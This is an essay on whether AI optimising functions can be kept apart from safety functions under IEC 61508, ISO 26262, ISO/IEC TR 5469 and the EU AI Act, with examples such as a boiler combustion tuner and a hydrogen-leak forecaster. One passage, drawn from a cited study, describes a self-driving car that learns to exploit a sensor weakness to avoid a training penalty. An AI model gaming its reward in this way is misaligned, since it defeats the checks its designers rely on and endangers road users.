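# Can AI functions be cleanly separated into safety-relevant and merely optimising roles?

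## What separates a safety function from an optimising one

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that use components such as sensors, controllers, valves or brakes to detect a dangerous situation and act on it. Engineers sort the functions of a machine, plant or vehicle into two groups. A safety function exists to prevent a specific hazardous event or limit its harm, while an optimising function exists to improve efficiency, performance, comfort or convenience. This classification determines how carefully each function must be built and who has to check it. Engineers developed it for equipment whose behaviour was specified in advance, and they now have to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), whose behaviour comes largely from training data.

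The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives two examples of AI functions in home heating. One adjusts combustion in the boiler to burn less gas, and the other learns the household's habits and schedules the heating around them. Neither has safety as its purpose, but a fault in the first may cause the boiler to produce carbon monoxide, catch fire or explode, while a fault in the second normally leads to a cold evening or a larger bill. The guidelines would therefore treat the combustion tuner as a safety component wherever the boiler's design allows such a failure, but not the scheduler. A cold night can be dangerous for a frail person, however, and the Commission accepts that a thermostat may need different treatment where children or vulnerable people use it.

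### The basic terms

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a chapter of teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses a washing machine as an example. The turning drum and the water are hazards, but they hurt nobody until someone opens the door mid-cycle, which is the hazardous event. The outcome can be anything from a wet floor to crushed fingers. Risk combines how often the event happens with how bad the results are. Engineers often write it as frequency multiplied by consequence, where "consequence" covers the whole range of outcomes. If a door usually only wets the floor when it springs open, the risk is small if this happens once in twenty years and large if it happens every week.

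The equipment under control is what contains the hazards, such as a washing machine, boiler, chemical tank or train. It does not include the safety systems, which engineers add after studying the hazards. An ordinary control system runs the equipment from day to day. In a process plant, this is the basic process control system, which is distinct from the system that shuts the plant down when there is danger.

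IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, defines a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for the equipment in respect of a specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) quotes this definition, and its plainest example is an emergency stop. The protective system is the hardware and software that carries out the function. Gas boilers can have a protective system for blocked flues. *EN 16830:2022*, a standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), describes its two parts as a sensing element that detects combustion products spilling into the room and a control that takes protective action to prevent suffocation.

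A demand is an event that requires a protective system to act to prevent harm. The blocked flue is a demand on the boiler's flue device. In Lundteigen's industrial example, the outlet valve of a pressurised tank closes unexpectedly and pressure starts to build. A protective function must then close the inlet, with a mechanical relief valve as backup.

A safety function's safety integrity level (SIL), graded from 1 to 4, specifies how reliably it must respond to demands. Lundteigen gives the reliability bands that IEC 61508 attaches to each level.

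| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand (PFD) | High demand or continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |

Low demand means less than one demand a year on average, and high demand means one a year or more. A function in continuous operation runs all the time as part of normal operation. A tank shutdown function with a PFD of 0.005 is in the SIL 2 band and may fail no more than once in 200 demands. Many railway signalling functions reach SIL 4, while some industries consider that level unrealistic and rule it out.

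A SIL applies to a single function, not to the controller that runs it, so one controller may run functions with different SILs and some with none. A function that fails more than one time in ten gets no SIL. Engineers conventionally place ordinary control systems at that threshold. When they add up the layers of protection around a hazard, they credit the control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and with none if the problem started in the control system itself.

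Car makers use a different scale, set out in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) run from A to D, with D the strictest. Electric power steering typically gets an ASIL D, because a sudden wrong movement of the wheel at speed leaves the driver little chance to recover. Functions that need no special safety measures, such as the memory that stores radio stations, fall below ASIL A in a class called QM, for "quality management".

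### Why engineers keep the two apart

Safety-grade development is expensive because a SIL sets a level of effort as well as a failure rate. The techniques that Lundteigen lists from IEC 61508 include using programming languages without features that are hard to verify, such as pointers and recursion, and, at SIL 3 and SIL 4, systematically checking the error-prone parts of the code. One ABB industrial controller does not allow loops in certain safety programs. An independent assessor has to review the system before start-up and at regular intervals afterwards, for example every five years. A company that applied all these requirements to every function of a plant would spend much of the money on functions whose failure hurts nobody.

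Simple systems are also easier to verify. Until the 1980s, protective logic ran on electromechanical relays, and when programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they should be used for safety at all. Relay behaviour was easy to follow, whereas software faults could stay hidden for years until a particular operating condition triggered them. The industry eventually found disciplined ways to use programmable systems, and the first edition of IEC 61508 came out in 1998. AI raises the same objection again, and it is harder to answer because a trained system's specification is implicit in its training data and reviewers cannot read through its logic as they would ordinary code. Lundteigen takes the current edition of the standard, from 2010, as not permitting AI. On that reading, a plant can use AI in its controls only if the roles are separated, with the learning system used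 to find savings and a simple, conventional system used for protection.

Safety functions and optimisers also change at different rates. An optimiser is worth having because somebody keeps improving it, or because it keeps adjusting itself to the season, the fuel or the occupants. Engineers change safety functions slowly on purpose. A new set-point or a replacement transmitter in a protective system may require them to revisit the original hazard analysis. If the optimiser sits outside the protective system, its developers can update it every week without revisiting that analysis.

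Separation can also reduce safety, which its advocates mention less often. Programmable systems improved self-diagnosis and the detection of dangerous conditions, and those who insisted on relays would have kept out both improvements. Lundteigen allows that a trained system might likewise cover situations its designers did not at first foresee, though it might also behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete. Strict separation would exclude that benefit along with the risk.

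### Purpose, consequence and architecture

People who call a function "not safety-related" may mean any of three things, and the three can come apart.

People may call something a safety function because of its purpose. An emergency stop is for preventing injury and a heating schedule is for comfort, and the difference is clear without examining how either works. The evidence is in the instructions for use, the technical file and the sales material. This makes the test easy to apply, but it also lets whoever writes those documents largely decide the answer. Control functions can also fall on the safety side. Functional safety covers them where safety depends on their working continuously, as it does in railway signalling and much machinery.

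A function may be called safety-relevant because of what happens when it fails, regardless of its stated purpose. CEN's *EN 14459:2021* (2021) gives makers of gas and oil appliances methods for classifying functions with particular regard to their behaviour under faults. In process plants, the usual tool is the hazard and operability study, a workshop in which specialists go through the plant section by section and ask what happens if flow, pressure, temperature or level departs from the design. Lundteigen works through one entry for a vessel that separates gas from liquid, in which a control valve closes when it should not and causes excessive pressure. The first existing defence listed is the control system, which regulates the pressure through an outlet valve. Ordinary control therefore appears in the same entry as both a cause of the danger and a protection against it, although it has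 no safety grade.

Or they may mean architecture, that is, whether the function can affect the safety function at all. If two programs share a processor, a sensor, a power supply or a valve, a fault in one can affect the other. Engineers multiply the risk reductions of separate protective layers on the assumption that a fault in one leaves the others intact. A sample assessor's checklist in Lundteigen's chapter includes whether the designers separated safety functions from the rest in both hardware and software. Egawa and Mariani list the uses of AI that a technical report on the subject, then still in draft, would cover. In one of them, conventional safety functions guard equipment that an AI system controls, which works only if the AI system cannot interfere with those functions.

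In household boilers, the safety and optimising roles may not belong to separate components. *EN 16830:2022* treats the regulator that keeps the water at the chosen temperature and the limiter that prevents overheating as parts of one temperature control function. IEC's (2026) standard for automatic burner controls includes controls that respond to wired or wireless signals from outside the appliance, such as remote control of burner operation, so even a scheduler on a distant server may be able to affect the burner.

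The tests classify the two heating functions differently. Both are optimisers by purpose. The combustion tuner is safety-relevant by consequence, meaning that it can change the likelihood or severity of harm whatever its stated purpose, and the scheduler normally is not. Judging by architecture may reverse this. Suppose the tuner runs on its own processor with no connection to the flue device, while the scheduler shares a chip with the overheating limiter and can use up its computing time. Then only the scheduler can disable a protection. If a manufacturer proves that the tuner runs on separate hardware, that shows it cannot disable the flue device, but the tuner might still fill the room with carbon monoxide.

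### An optimiser that works as specified

All three tests can miss a function that never fails and doesn't interfere with any safety function, but makes the equipment more dangerous by working as intended. The combustion tuner is an example. A boiler normally takes in more air than the flame needs, and an efficient tuner reduces this surplus because it carries heat up the flue. With less surplus air, a disturbance that the boiler would once have tolerated, such as a partly blocked intake, can produce carbon monoxide, even though the tuner still meets its specification. The flue device is intact, but it has to act more often, and each time it might fail.

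The tuner's purpose is still efficiency, and it has no architectural connection to the flue device. The consequence test finds no failure, which Egawa and Mariani describe as either the loss of a required function or operation "in any way other than as required", because the tuner is operating as required.

Hazard analysis can address this if the analyst knows where the optimiser will operate. It is supposed to cover normal operation as well as breakdowns, so an analyst who knows that the tuner will trim the air can set a lower limit on it or design the flue device for more frequent demands. The operating range of fixed logic is documented, but an optimiser that goes on learning may have moved by its second winter to settings that nobody considered. There may be no change request to trigger a review, because the developer has changed nothing. The number of demands a year also determines which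 column of the SIL table applies to the flue device, so a change in how the boiler runs can undermine the basis on which engineers graded its protection. The size of this effect can be calculated, and in many installations it may be negligible.

### The question, and what would count as evidence

The question is whether engineers and regulators can sort AI functions once into those that safety depends on and those that merely optimise, and then rely on the result, or whether an optimising function can become safety-relevant without anyone reclassifying it.

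Several findings would favour clean separation. Experimenters might overload or corrupt an optimiser and find that the safety function beside it still meets its deadlines. Operators might run learning optimisers behind independent limits for years without any increase in demands on those limits. Investigators might check whether non-safety software contributed to past accidents and find that it seldom did. It would also help if the exceptions were plainly misclassified functions, since classifying them correctly would fix the problem.

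Showing that the two roles cannot be cleanly separated requires examples of functions that engineers reasonably labelled as optimising but that still contributed to harm. One would be a comfort or efficiency function that delays a protective one because they share a processor. Others would be an optimiser that meets its specification but raises the rate of demands on a safety function, and a convenience feature that people come to rely on so much that its limits become dangerous.

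A well-investigated accident proves that a route to harm exists but gives little indication of how common it is. Recall records cover many more products, but manufacturers mostly file them when something is defective. An optimiser that raises risk while working as designed may rarely appear in these records, so a shortage of such entries is weak evidence that it does not happen.

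## How engineering standards classify functions

Engineering standards classify a function by more than its stated purpose. Under IEC 61508, whether an ordinary control system falls in the safety class depends mainly on how reliable its designers claim it is. ISO 26262 grades a vehicle function by what could happen if it malfunctions, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, grades an AI system by its influence on a safety function. Under any of the three, an optimiser can change class without a change to its code.

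### When a control system may stay outside the safety class

Part 1 of IEC 61508 covers control systems whose failures place demands on a protective system. In clause 7.5.2.4 of a late draft of the first edition, IEC (1997) set four conditions for designers who do not want to treat such a control system as safety-related:

- They may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 (10⁻⁵) per hour.
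- They must support the rate they claim with operating experience from a similar application, a reliability analysis that follows a recognised procedure, or an industry database for generic equipment.
- They must identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and allow for them in the safety requirements.
- They must keep the control system separate and independent from the safety-related systems and from other measures that reduce the risk.

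*Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*, a support page from the industrial controls maker Omron, reproduces a 2005 IEC summary with the same four conditions.

A rate of 0.00001 per hour means one dangerous failure every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The limit applies to the failure rate that can be claimed for the equipment, not to how it actually performs. A controller may well run for 30 years without a dangerous failure, but the designers of the protective system must still plan for at least one every 11 years.

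The figure is also the upper edge of the SIL 1 band for continuous operation. Designers who claim a better one are in effect claiming a safety integrity level and must meet its requirements. IEC notes that this may be worthwhile for plants that need very high integrity, because a more reliable control system places fewer demands on the protection behind it. The same controller can therefore belong to either class, depending on how much the safety argument relies on it.

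A boiler maker could leave the combustion tuner outside the safety class by designing the flue device to cope with one dangerous tuner failure every 11 years. If the maker later fitted a cheaper flue device and justified the change by the tuner's excellent record, the tuner would become safety-related, even though its purpose and software had not changed.

Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, likewise concludes that the control system may or may not be safety-related. Ladkin also shows that the standard's definition of a safety function can leave out equipment that protects people. The definition refers to achieving or maintaining a safe state, but an airbag reduces injuries without returning a crashed car to a safe state. Ladkin suggests counting the airbag as an "honorary safety function".

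Software that learns has more trouble meeting the evidence condition. If a system's true rate were 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, the chance of seeing none in 300,000 hours would be about 5%. It therefore takes roughly 300,000 failure-free hours to support the claim with 95% confidence. A single plant would need 34 years. A thousand boilers would accumulate the same hours in less than a fortnight, provided they all ran the same version and somebody recorded every dangerous failure. But if each boiler's tuner adapts to its own household, each runs a different version, and the pooled hours are weak evidence about any one of them. The designers can avoid this problem by claiming a higher failure rate, such as one dangerous failure a year, and building stronger protection to match.

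It is also hard to foresee how a trained system will fail. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how machine learning affects the assumptions behind car safety standards. They point out that a training set contains only some of the inputs a system will meet, and may contain too few of the dangerous ones because these are rare. The error rate developers measure may also differ from the system's error rate in use.

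The IEC lists conditions that protective measures must meet before engineers can treat them as independent. The measures must work in different ways and use different types of equipment. They may not share operating, maintenance or test procedures, or any parts or services, such as a power supply, whose failure could make them all fail dangerously. Engineers must also separate them physically so that a foreseeable failure in one does not affect the others. If the measures don't meet all these conditions, engineers need an analysis showing that a shared failure is sufficiently unlikely.

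A related rule applies when one system carries safety functions with different SILs. If the designers cannot show that the functions are independent, every part the functions share must meet the highest of those levels. For the same reason, engineers are unlikely to be able to grade functions separately inside a single neural network. Salay and colleagues discuss "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Engineers may be able to identify parts of such a network that seem to do distinct jobs, but these parts emerge during training, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. If one network both saved energy and kept the car in its lane, there would be no stable boundary between the two jobs, and the whole network would have to meet the higher level.

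Clause 7.5.2.4 concerns demands caused by failures of the control system, so it does not cover an optimiser that causes more demands while working as intended. Other clauses partly address this gap. Analysts must record the demand rates they assumed and keep the hazard analysis up to date until the plant closes. Whoever plans a protective system's maintenance must agree the plan with those responsible for any non-safety system that can place demands on the protective system.

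The standard also requires a further hazard analysis if later decisions change the basis of earlier ones. Ladkin finds this inadequate even for conventional software. The standard's life cycle shows one stage for hazard analysis, near the start, although new hazards turn up during design, coding and integration. A learning optimiser makes the problem worse because it can change the basis of the analysis without anyone making a decision.

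### The limit of ten in process plants

Plant owners and system integrators in the process industry follow IEC 61511. Lundteigen calls it the end users' standard, because manufacturers more often use IEC 61508. IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction credited to a basic process control system to a factor of ten, unless engineers have built that system to the safety standard.

Engineers call this reduction the risk reduction factor, which is the reciprocal of the PFD. The threshold for SIL 1 is a factor of 10 for functions that act on demand and one failure in 11 years for equipment that runs continuously.

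Suppose a feed disturbance unrelated to the control system would cause excessive pressure in a vessel once a year. The analyst may assume that the control system handles nine out of ten disturbances, so one reaches the shutdown system every ten years. If the shutdown system has a PFD of 0.005, the vessel will be over-pressurised about once in 2,000 years. Even if records show that the control system handles 99 out of 100 disturbances, the analyst still has to use nine out of ten.

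This caution leaves some margin for an optimiser to make things worse. If the optimiser moves the plant to a less forgiving operating point, where the control system deals with only 95 disturbances out of 100, five times as many reach the shutdown system as before. The calculation still holds because it allowed for ten. If the control system deals with only 80, the plant is twice as dangerous as calculated, even if no one has reclassified anything.

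### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers who follow ISO 26262 start from a hazardous event, which combines a malfunction with a driving situation, and rate its severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how often the car is in that situation. E2 typically covers less than 1% of driving time, E3 between 1% and 10%, and E4 more than 10%. Controllability describes how many drivers, or other people involved, could avoid the harm. C1 means at least 99%, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%. An event that injures nobody is rated S0, one that people can generally control is rated C0, and neither needs an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

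The standard gives the result for each combination in a lookup table. Adding the three numbers produces the same answer.

| Severity + exposure + controllability | Grade | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM | 18 |
| 7 | ASIL A | 8 |
| 8 | ASIL B | 6 |
| 9 | ASIL C | 3 |
| 10 | ASIL D | 1 |

Half of the 36 combinations lead to QM, and eight of those 18 are one step away from ASIL A.

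An electric car might have a function that recirculates cabin air to save heating energy and learns how long it can do so before the windows fog up. Its purpose is efficiency. In the hazardous event, it recirculates for too long on a cold, wet day, the windscreen fogs over at speed, and the car hits something. An analyst might rate the severity S3, because people could die, and the exposure E2, because the car spends less than 1% of its driving time at speed in such weather. Controllability would be C1, because windscreens fog gradually and nearly every driver can find the defrost button without looking. These ratings sum to 6, so the function is classified as QM.

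In the next model, the designers remove the button and put the defrost control in a touchscreen menu. In trials, only 95% of drivers clear the windscreen in time. Controllability becomes C2, the sum is 7, and the function needs ASIL A. If fewer than 90% managed it, the function would need ASIL B. The recirculation software is identical in both models, and the team that wrote it may not know that another team has moved the control. Selling the original car in a colder and wetter country could also raise the function's classification, by increasing the exposure from E2 to E3.

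The probability that the function fails does not affect its grade. A trained model that misjudges the humidity every week gets the same grade as a simple timer that fails once in ten years. The grade determines how rigorously the developers must work. Salay and colleagues counted 75 software development techniques in the relevant part of the standard. For ASIL D, for instance, the standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, in which a second element does the same job.

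ISO 26262 also defines a hazard as harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues object that drivers can become complacent when they overestimate an assistance system, or lose the skill to take over from it, without any malfunction or misuse. They recommend widening the definition to include harm from the way people and vehicles interact. But they think some strange behaviours of learned systems need no new rules. For example, a self-driving car might learn to avoid a penalty for driving too close to others by exploiting a weakness in its sensors so that it cannot detect the gap. The existing standard covers this failure because engineers can trace it to a fault in the reward that the developers set during training.

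In 2022 ISO published a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a malfunction, including those from foreseeable misuse. It widened the analysis car makers have to do but does not assign ASILs. If a recirculation function works as designed but leaves the windscreen slightly hazier all winter, it could raise a concern under ISO 21448 and still be rated QM under ISO 26262.

### How far apart two assessments can be

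All these grades depend on estimates, so small differences between assessors can change them. If one assessor rates a hazard S3, E4 and C3 and another rates it one step lower on all three, the first assigns ASIL D and the second ASIL A. For the fogged windscreen, an assessor who thought the weather slightly more common and drivers slightly slower to react would assign ASIL B instead of QM. Each SIL band spans a factor of ten, so two analysts whose estimates of how often a hazard occurs differ by that much will usually specify neighbouring levels.

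Assessors may also disagree about which event to rate. Ladkin complains that IEC 61508 gives no guidance on how close an event must be to the harm before it counts as a hazardous event. Ladkin says most engineers familiar with the standard take the term to mean an accident or its direct precursor. Even then, one analyst might assess the fogged windscreen and another the collision that follows. These events differ in frequency and in the driver's opportunities to intervene. Analysts may also use either numerical or qualitative methods, and IEC accepts both.

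In 2017, Khastgir and colleagues treated disagreement between experts as a weakness of automotive hazard analysis, and proposed rules that tie severity and controllability ratings to measurable quantities. Such rules should work best where good measurements exist, such as collision speed. They help less with a new assistance feature, because nobody yet knows how drivers will react to it. A car maker also has the most to gain from an optimistic rating for such a feature, since a controllability rating of C1 rather than C2 may keep it in QM and save the cost of safety-grade development.

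### Usage levels for AI

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024. It sorts AI systems by usage level, which describes their relation to a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI system |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make automatic decisions about its function |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make such decisions, for example because it only runs diagnostics |
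| B1 | Helps engineers to develop a safety-related system, and the resulting function can make automatic decisions using AI |
| B2 | Helps engineers to develop a safety-related system, but the resulting function cannot make such decisions |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can influence one indirectly |
| D | Is not part of a safety function and has no influence on one, because of sufficient segregation and behaviour control |

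A separate scale sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review a Class I system using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are sufficient only when combined with other methods. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains that developers can use an AI system at level D because established risk reduction measures already apply to the equipment around it. They can even let the model keep updating itself in operation. The developer of a Class III model therefore has a strong reason to argue for level D.

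The words "no influence" separate level D from level C. Segregation covers the architecture, for example giving the AI system its own processor and preventing it from writing to the safety controller. Behaviour control covers what the AI system may do to the equipment. The combustion tuner would still affect demands if it ran on separate hardware. This seems to be an indirect influence, which would put the tuner at level C. A fixed lower limit on the air supply, enforced by something other than the tuner, would restrict the effect but not remove it.

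If "no influence" includes any effect on the number of demands, few useful optimisers can qualify for level D, because most act on the same equipment that the safety function protects. Even the heating scheduler changes how often the burner starts. A narrower reading would require only that the AI system cannot stop the safety function from working when a demand comes. Many more systems would qualify, but level D would no longer mean that an AI system leaves the overall risk unchanged. A workable compromise would allow level D when the hazard analysis has covered everything the AI system can do within its enforced limits.

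ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report for machine builders, explains how to include machine learning in the ordinary risk assessment for machinery. It covers learning systems that act within specified limits. It excludes systems designed to go beyond those limits with unpredictable effects, as well as AI in safety-related sensors and controls. If a packaging machine may learn any speed up to a fixed maximum, the analyst can assess it at every speed in that range, and later learning does not invalidate the result. Limits therefore largely solve the problem of an optimiser drifting to settings nobody considered, as long as the analyst has chosen the right quantities to limit. If the machine adjusts several settings, each may stay within its own limit while the analyst has never assessed the combination.

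Both documents are technical reports, so they give guidance but set no binding requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, from TR 5469. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still listed it as a committee draft and wrote that existing practice relied on guidelines because no standard covered the use of AI in safety-critical systems.

### A hydrogen-leak forecaster at level D

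Flehmig and colleagues describe a level D classification in unusual detail. Their AI system is for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into the enclosed space around the tank connection, it can reach 4% of the air, the lower flammability limit, above which the mixture can burn. An emergency shutdown then closes the valves and stops the pumps. Because a shutdown is costly and disruptive, the researchers want to give operators enough warning to avoid one.

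In their system, a group of small neural networks estimates the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction, then forecasts how the hydrogen will spread. If the predicted concentration approaches the limit, the display recommends slower fuelling, more ventilation or water sprinklers, and the operators decide whether to act.

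The argument for level D is that the emergency shutdown does not depend on the forecaster. The shutdown system uses its own conventional logic, with no AI, and meets its required SIL by itself. The forecaster can make recommendations but cannot operate any equipment. An input guard checks for damaged sensor data, and a monitoring component flags conditions unlike those in the training data. Even if all of these failed, the shutdown would still act once the sensors measured 4%. The researchers also accept that data-driven models cannot reach the low failure rates required of safety functions, another reason to keep the forecaster advisory.

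This is a good argument about the automatic shutdown. However, the two systems share sensors. These belong to the shutdown system, and the forecaster receives copies of their readings. If data can flow only from the sensors to the forecaster, the forecaster cannot disturb the shutdown. But if a sensor reads too low, both systems will receive the wrong reading, so the operators get no warning and the valves stay open. This common cause failure does not contradict level D, which concerns the AI system's influence on the safety function. But it means that an analyst should not count the warning and the shutdown as two independent layers of protection.

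The forecaster's influence on the operators is harder to reconcile with level D, because the forecaster is there to influence them. Operators can trigger the emergency shutdown by hand as well as start the ventilation. Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?* explains that a safety-related system includes the human elements necessary to carry out a safety function. If a fuelling station's safety argument relies on operators acting before the automatic shutdown does, the forecaster influences a safety function through them, which fits the description of level C. The forecaster might even count as a safety function itself if judged by its purpose, which is to prevent a dangerous build-up of hydrogen.

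Whether this matters depends on how the forecasts go wrong. Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested their models on 32 experiments and simulations of leaks in a 5.8-metre channel, and few of the leaks exceeded 0.8 grams per second. The networks severely underestimated the rate of leaks above 1 gram per second, which makes the forecast concentration too low as well. The researchers acknowledge that the system would underestimate the hazard from the worst leaks. The system also fixes its estimate of the leak rate after ten seconds, so it would not account for a leak that grew later.

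The average error in the forecast concentration was 1.8 percentage points when the researchers supplied the true leak rate, and 2.5 points when the system had to estimate it. They consider the increase acceptable, but the shutdown limit is only 4%, so 2.5 points is more than half the limit. The 95% margins of error were 12.8 points wide on average. These averages include many readings far above 4%, and the forecasts may be more precise near the limit. If they are not, an operator who sees a forecast of 3% learns little about whether the concentration will pass 4%.

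Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to start a protective measure when a forecast is uncertain. They argue that this adds no risk because the shutdown remains available. This is convincing for forecasts that are too high, which cause unnecessary ventilation or a delay in fuelling. But a forecast that is too low might lead operators to wait when the sensor reading alone would have made them act. The shutdown would then be needed in a situation that earlier ventilation could have prevented.

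The classification is also provisional. The input guard and the monitoring component, which provide much of the behaviour control, still need a concrete implementation. Flehmig and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and level D as their interpretation of TR 5469. They have tested the accuracy of the forecasts but not yet how operators respond to them. For now, level D is reasonable for the forecaster's relation to the automatic shutdown, but level C describes its relation to anything operators do by hand. Since a SIL belongs to a single safety function and not to a whole controller, it would make sense to assign a separate usage level for each safety function that an AI system might affect.

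## How EU and US rules draw the line

Engineering standards sort functions into several grades, but the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has only two classes for AI inside regulated products such as boilers and lifts. An AI component is "high-risk" if it is a safety component and the product's own safety law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Otherwise, the high-risk obligations do not apply. The classification therefore depends heavily on the definition of a safety component, which the EU rewrote in July 2026.

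### The definition before and after the amendment

Under the original definition in Article 3(14) of the EU AI Act, a component was a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function for the product, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangered "the health and safety of persons or property". The Act did not explain what a safety function was. A provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, could take the term to mean the purpose for which it built the component, while an inspector could take it to mean anything the component did that happened to keep people safe.

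The legislators settled this in favour of purpose in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They explained in recital 7 that the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. They made three changes:

- Article 3(14) now defines a safety function. A component fulfils one if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Recital 7 leaves it to the provider to determine that purpose.
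- Under the new Article 6(1a), AI systems are not safety components if they are "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of certain jobs. These are optimising performance, making a service more efficient, assisting users, automation, convenience and quality control.
- Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion. An AI system is a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".

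The failure alternative in Article 3(14) stayed as it was.

A provider cannot apply Article 6(1a)'s seemingly broad exemption for optimisers without first deciding whether the optimiser affects safety. The combustion tuner's only job is to optimise performance, but to claim the exemption, its maker must show that the tuner deals only with "non-safety related aspects" of that job. Article 6(1a) contains no method for deciding this, so the maker has to turn to Article 6(1b) and work out whether a failure would endanger anyone, as the original definition already required. For optimisers, the amended text therefore leads to much the same test as before, although a provider who finds no dangerous failure can now cite an express exclusion.

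The amendment probably makes more difference to components that protect people but are described by their providers as something else. Suppose a gas hob recognises an unattended pan and turns down the flame, and its maker sells this as a way to avoid burnt food. On a broad reading of the old text, the feature fulfilled a safety function because it prevents kitchen fires. Now it does so only if fire prevention is one of the purposes the maker has given it. It could still qualify through the failure alternative, depending on whether a hob that misses a pan is compared with one whose feature works, which would leave the cook safer, or with an ordinary hob, which arguably would not.

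In recital 7, the words "non-safety related" apply only to quality control, so optimisation and convenience appear to be excluded unconditionally. However, the recital concerns only what counts as a safety function, and a system without one can still qualify because of what happens when it fails. The recital also refers to what the provider intends, while Article 6(1a) refers to how people use the system. If a hospital relies on a heating scheduler to keep a ward warm enough for newborn babies, it is hard to say that the hospital uses it solely for comfort, even if the provider intended nothing else.

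The rules are also unclear about damage to property, which Article 3(14) mentions but Article 6(1b) does not. An AI system might adjust the pressure in tanks at an unstaffed site to save energy, and its failure might burst a tank without injuring anyone. The system is a safety component under the failure alternative. If its provider invoked Article 6(1a), the override in Article 6(1b) would not clearly apply. A court would probably hold that a system that could burst a tank is not "non-safety related", but the text leaves room for argument.

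### Purpose and failure in the draft guidelines

The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the legislators signed the amendment. The guidelines interpret the original definition, but their account of a safety function is almost identical to the one the legislators adopted. They acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) predicts that national authorities will start from them anyway, so a provider who departs from them will need to record its reasons. The Commission closed its consultation on 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, but its website still carried the draft in early December.

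The European Commission counts more than alarms and emergency stops as safety functions. Its list also includes supervising or controlling another system that performs a safety function, and detecting that parts need maintenance if neglecting them could hurt someone. An AI system can therefore have a safety function even if it never operates any equipment.

The failure alternative is also broad, because the Commission counts wrong outputs, loss of availability, unstable or drifting performance, and delays as failures or malfunctions. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, but it can arise indirectly, such as when the AI system prevents a protective response. On this reading, a heating scheduler might be a safety component if it shares a processor with the boiler's overheating limiter and could therefore delay it, even though a wrong schedule is harmless in itself.

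The Commission illustrates the two alternatives with these examples, among others:

| AI function | Stated purpose | Result of a failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning gas combustion | Energy efficiency | Carbon monoxide, fire or explosion | Yes, if the appliance's design allows such a failure |
| Scheduling household heating | Lower energy use | Discomfort or higher bills | No |
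| Timing lift doors and detecting obstacles | Efficient lift operation | The doors injure someone | Can be |
| Lane assistance in a car | Better user experience | Unexpected steering causes a collision | Can be |
| Targeting crop spraying | Less use of chemicals | Chemicals endanger people nearby | Can be |

The lift example shows why the failure alternative is needed. A system that stops doors from closing on people protects them, but a provider might describe its purpose as efficient operation. That description does not decide the classification, because the doors can hurt someone if the system fails. In the lane assistance example, the Commission considers only the risk that the system steers unexpectedly, not the risk that the driver stops paying attention because it usually works.

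Crop spraying fits less neatly under failure. The Commission is concerned that the system might not adequately account for people nearby. If its developers designed it only to find weeds, a sprayer that treats a weed next to a walker is working as specified. Counting the developers' omission as a failure would extend the failure alternative beyond breakdowns, and it might then cover a combustion tuner whose designers let it reduce the air supply too far. But the Commission's general explanation refers to faults such as programming errors and to outside influences such as unforeseen input formats, so the sprayer may just be a loosely worded example.

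The draft does not make clear how far a protective device behind the optimiser affects whether the optimiser counts as safety-relevant. A boiler maker could argue that a tuner fault will not lead to carbon monoxide poisoning because the flue device will shut the burner off first. Before accepting that argument, engineers would check that the flue device was independent and reliable enough. The Commission's condition about the appliance's design could allow for the same analysis but does not spell it out.

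### A narrower test for critical infrastructure

The Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For these uses, the European Commission's draft adds that a system is high-risk only if it is for use by an organisation that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same AI system is therefore outside the category when an undesignated operator uses it. Operators need not tell their suppliers whether they have been designated, so a provider may not know whether its product will be high-risk.

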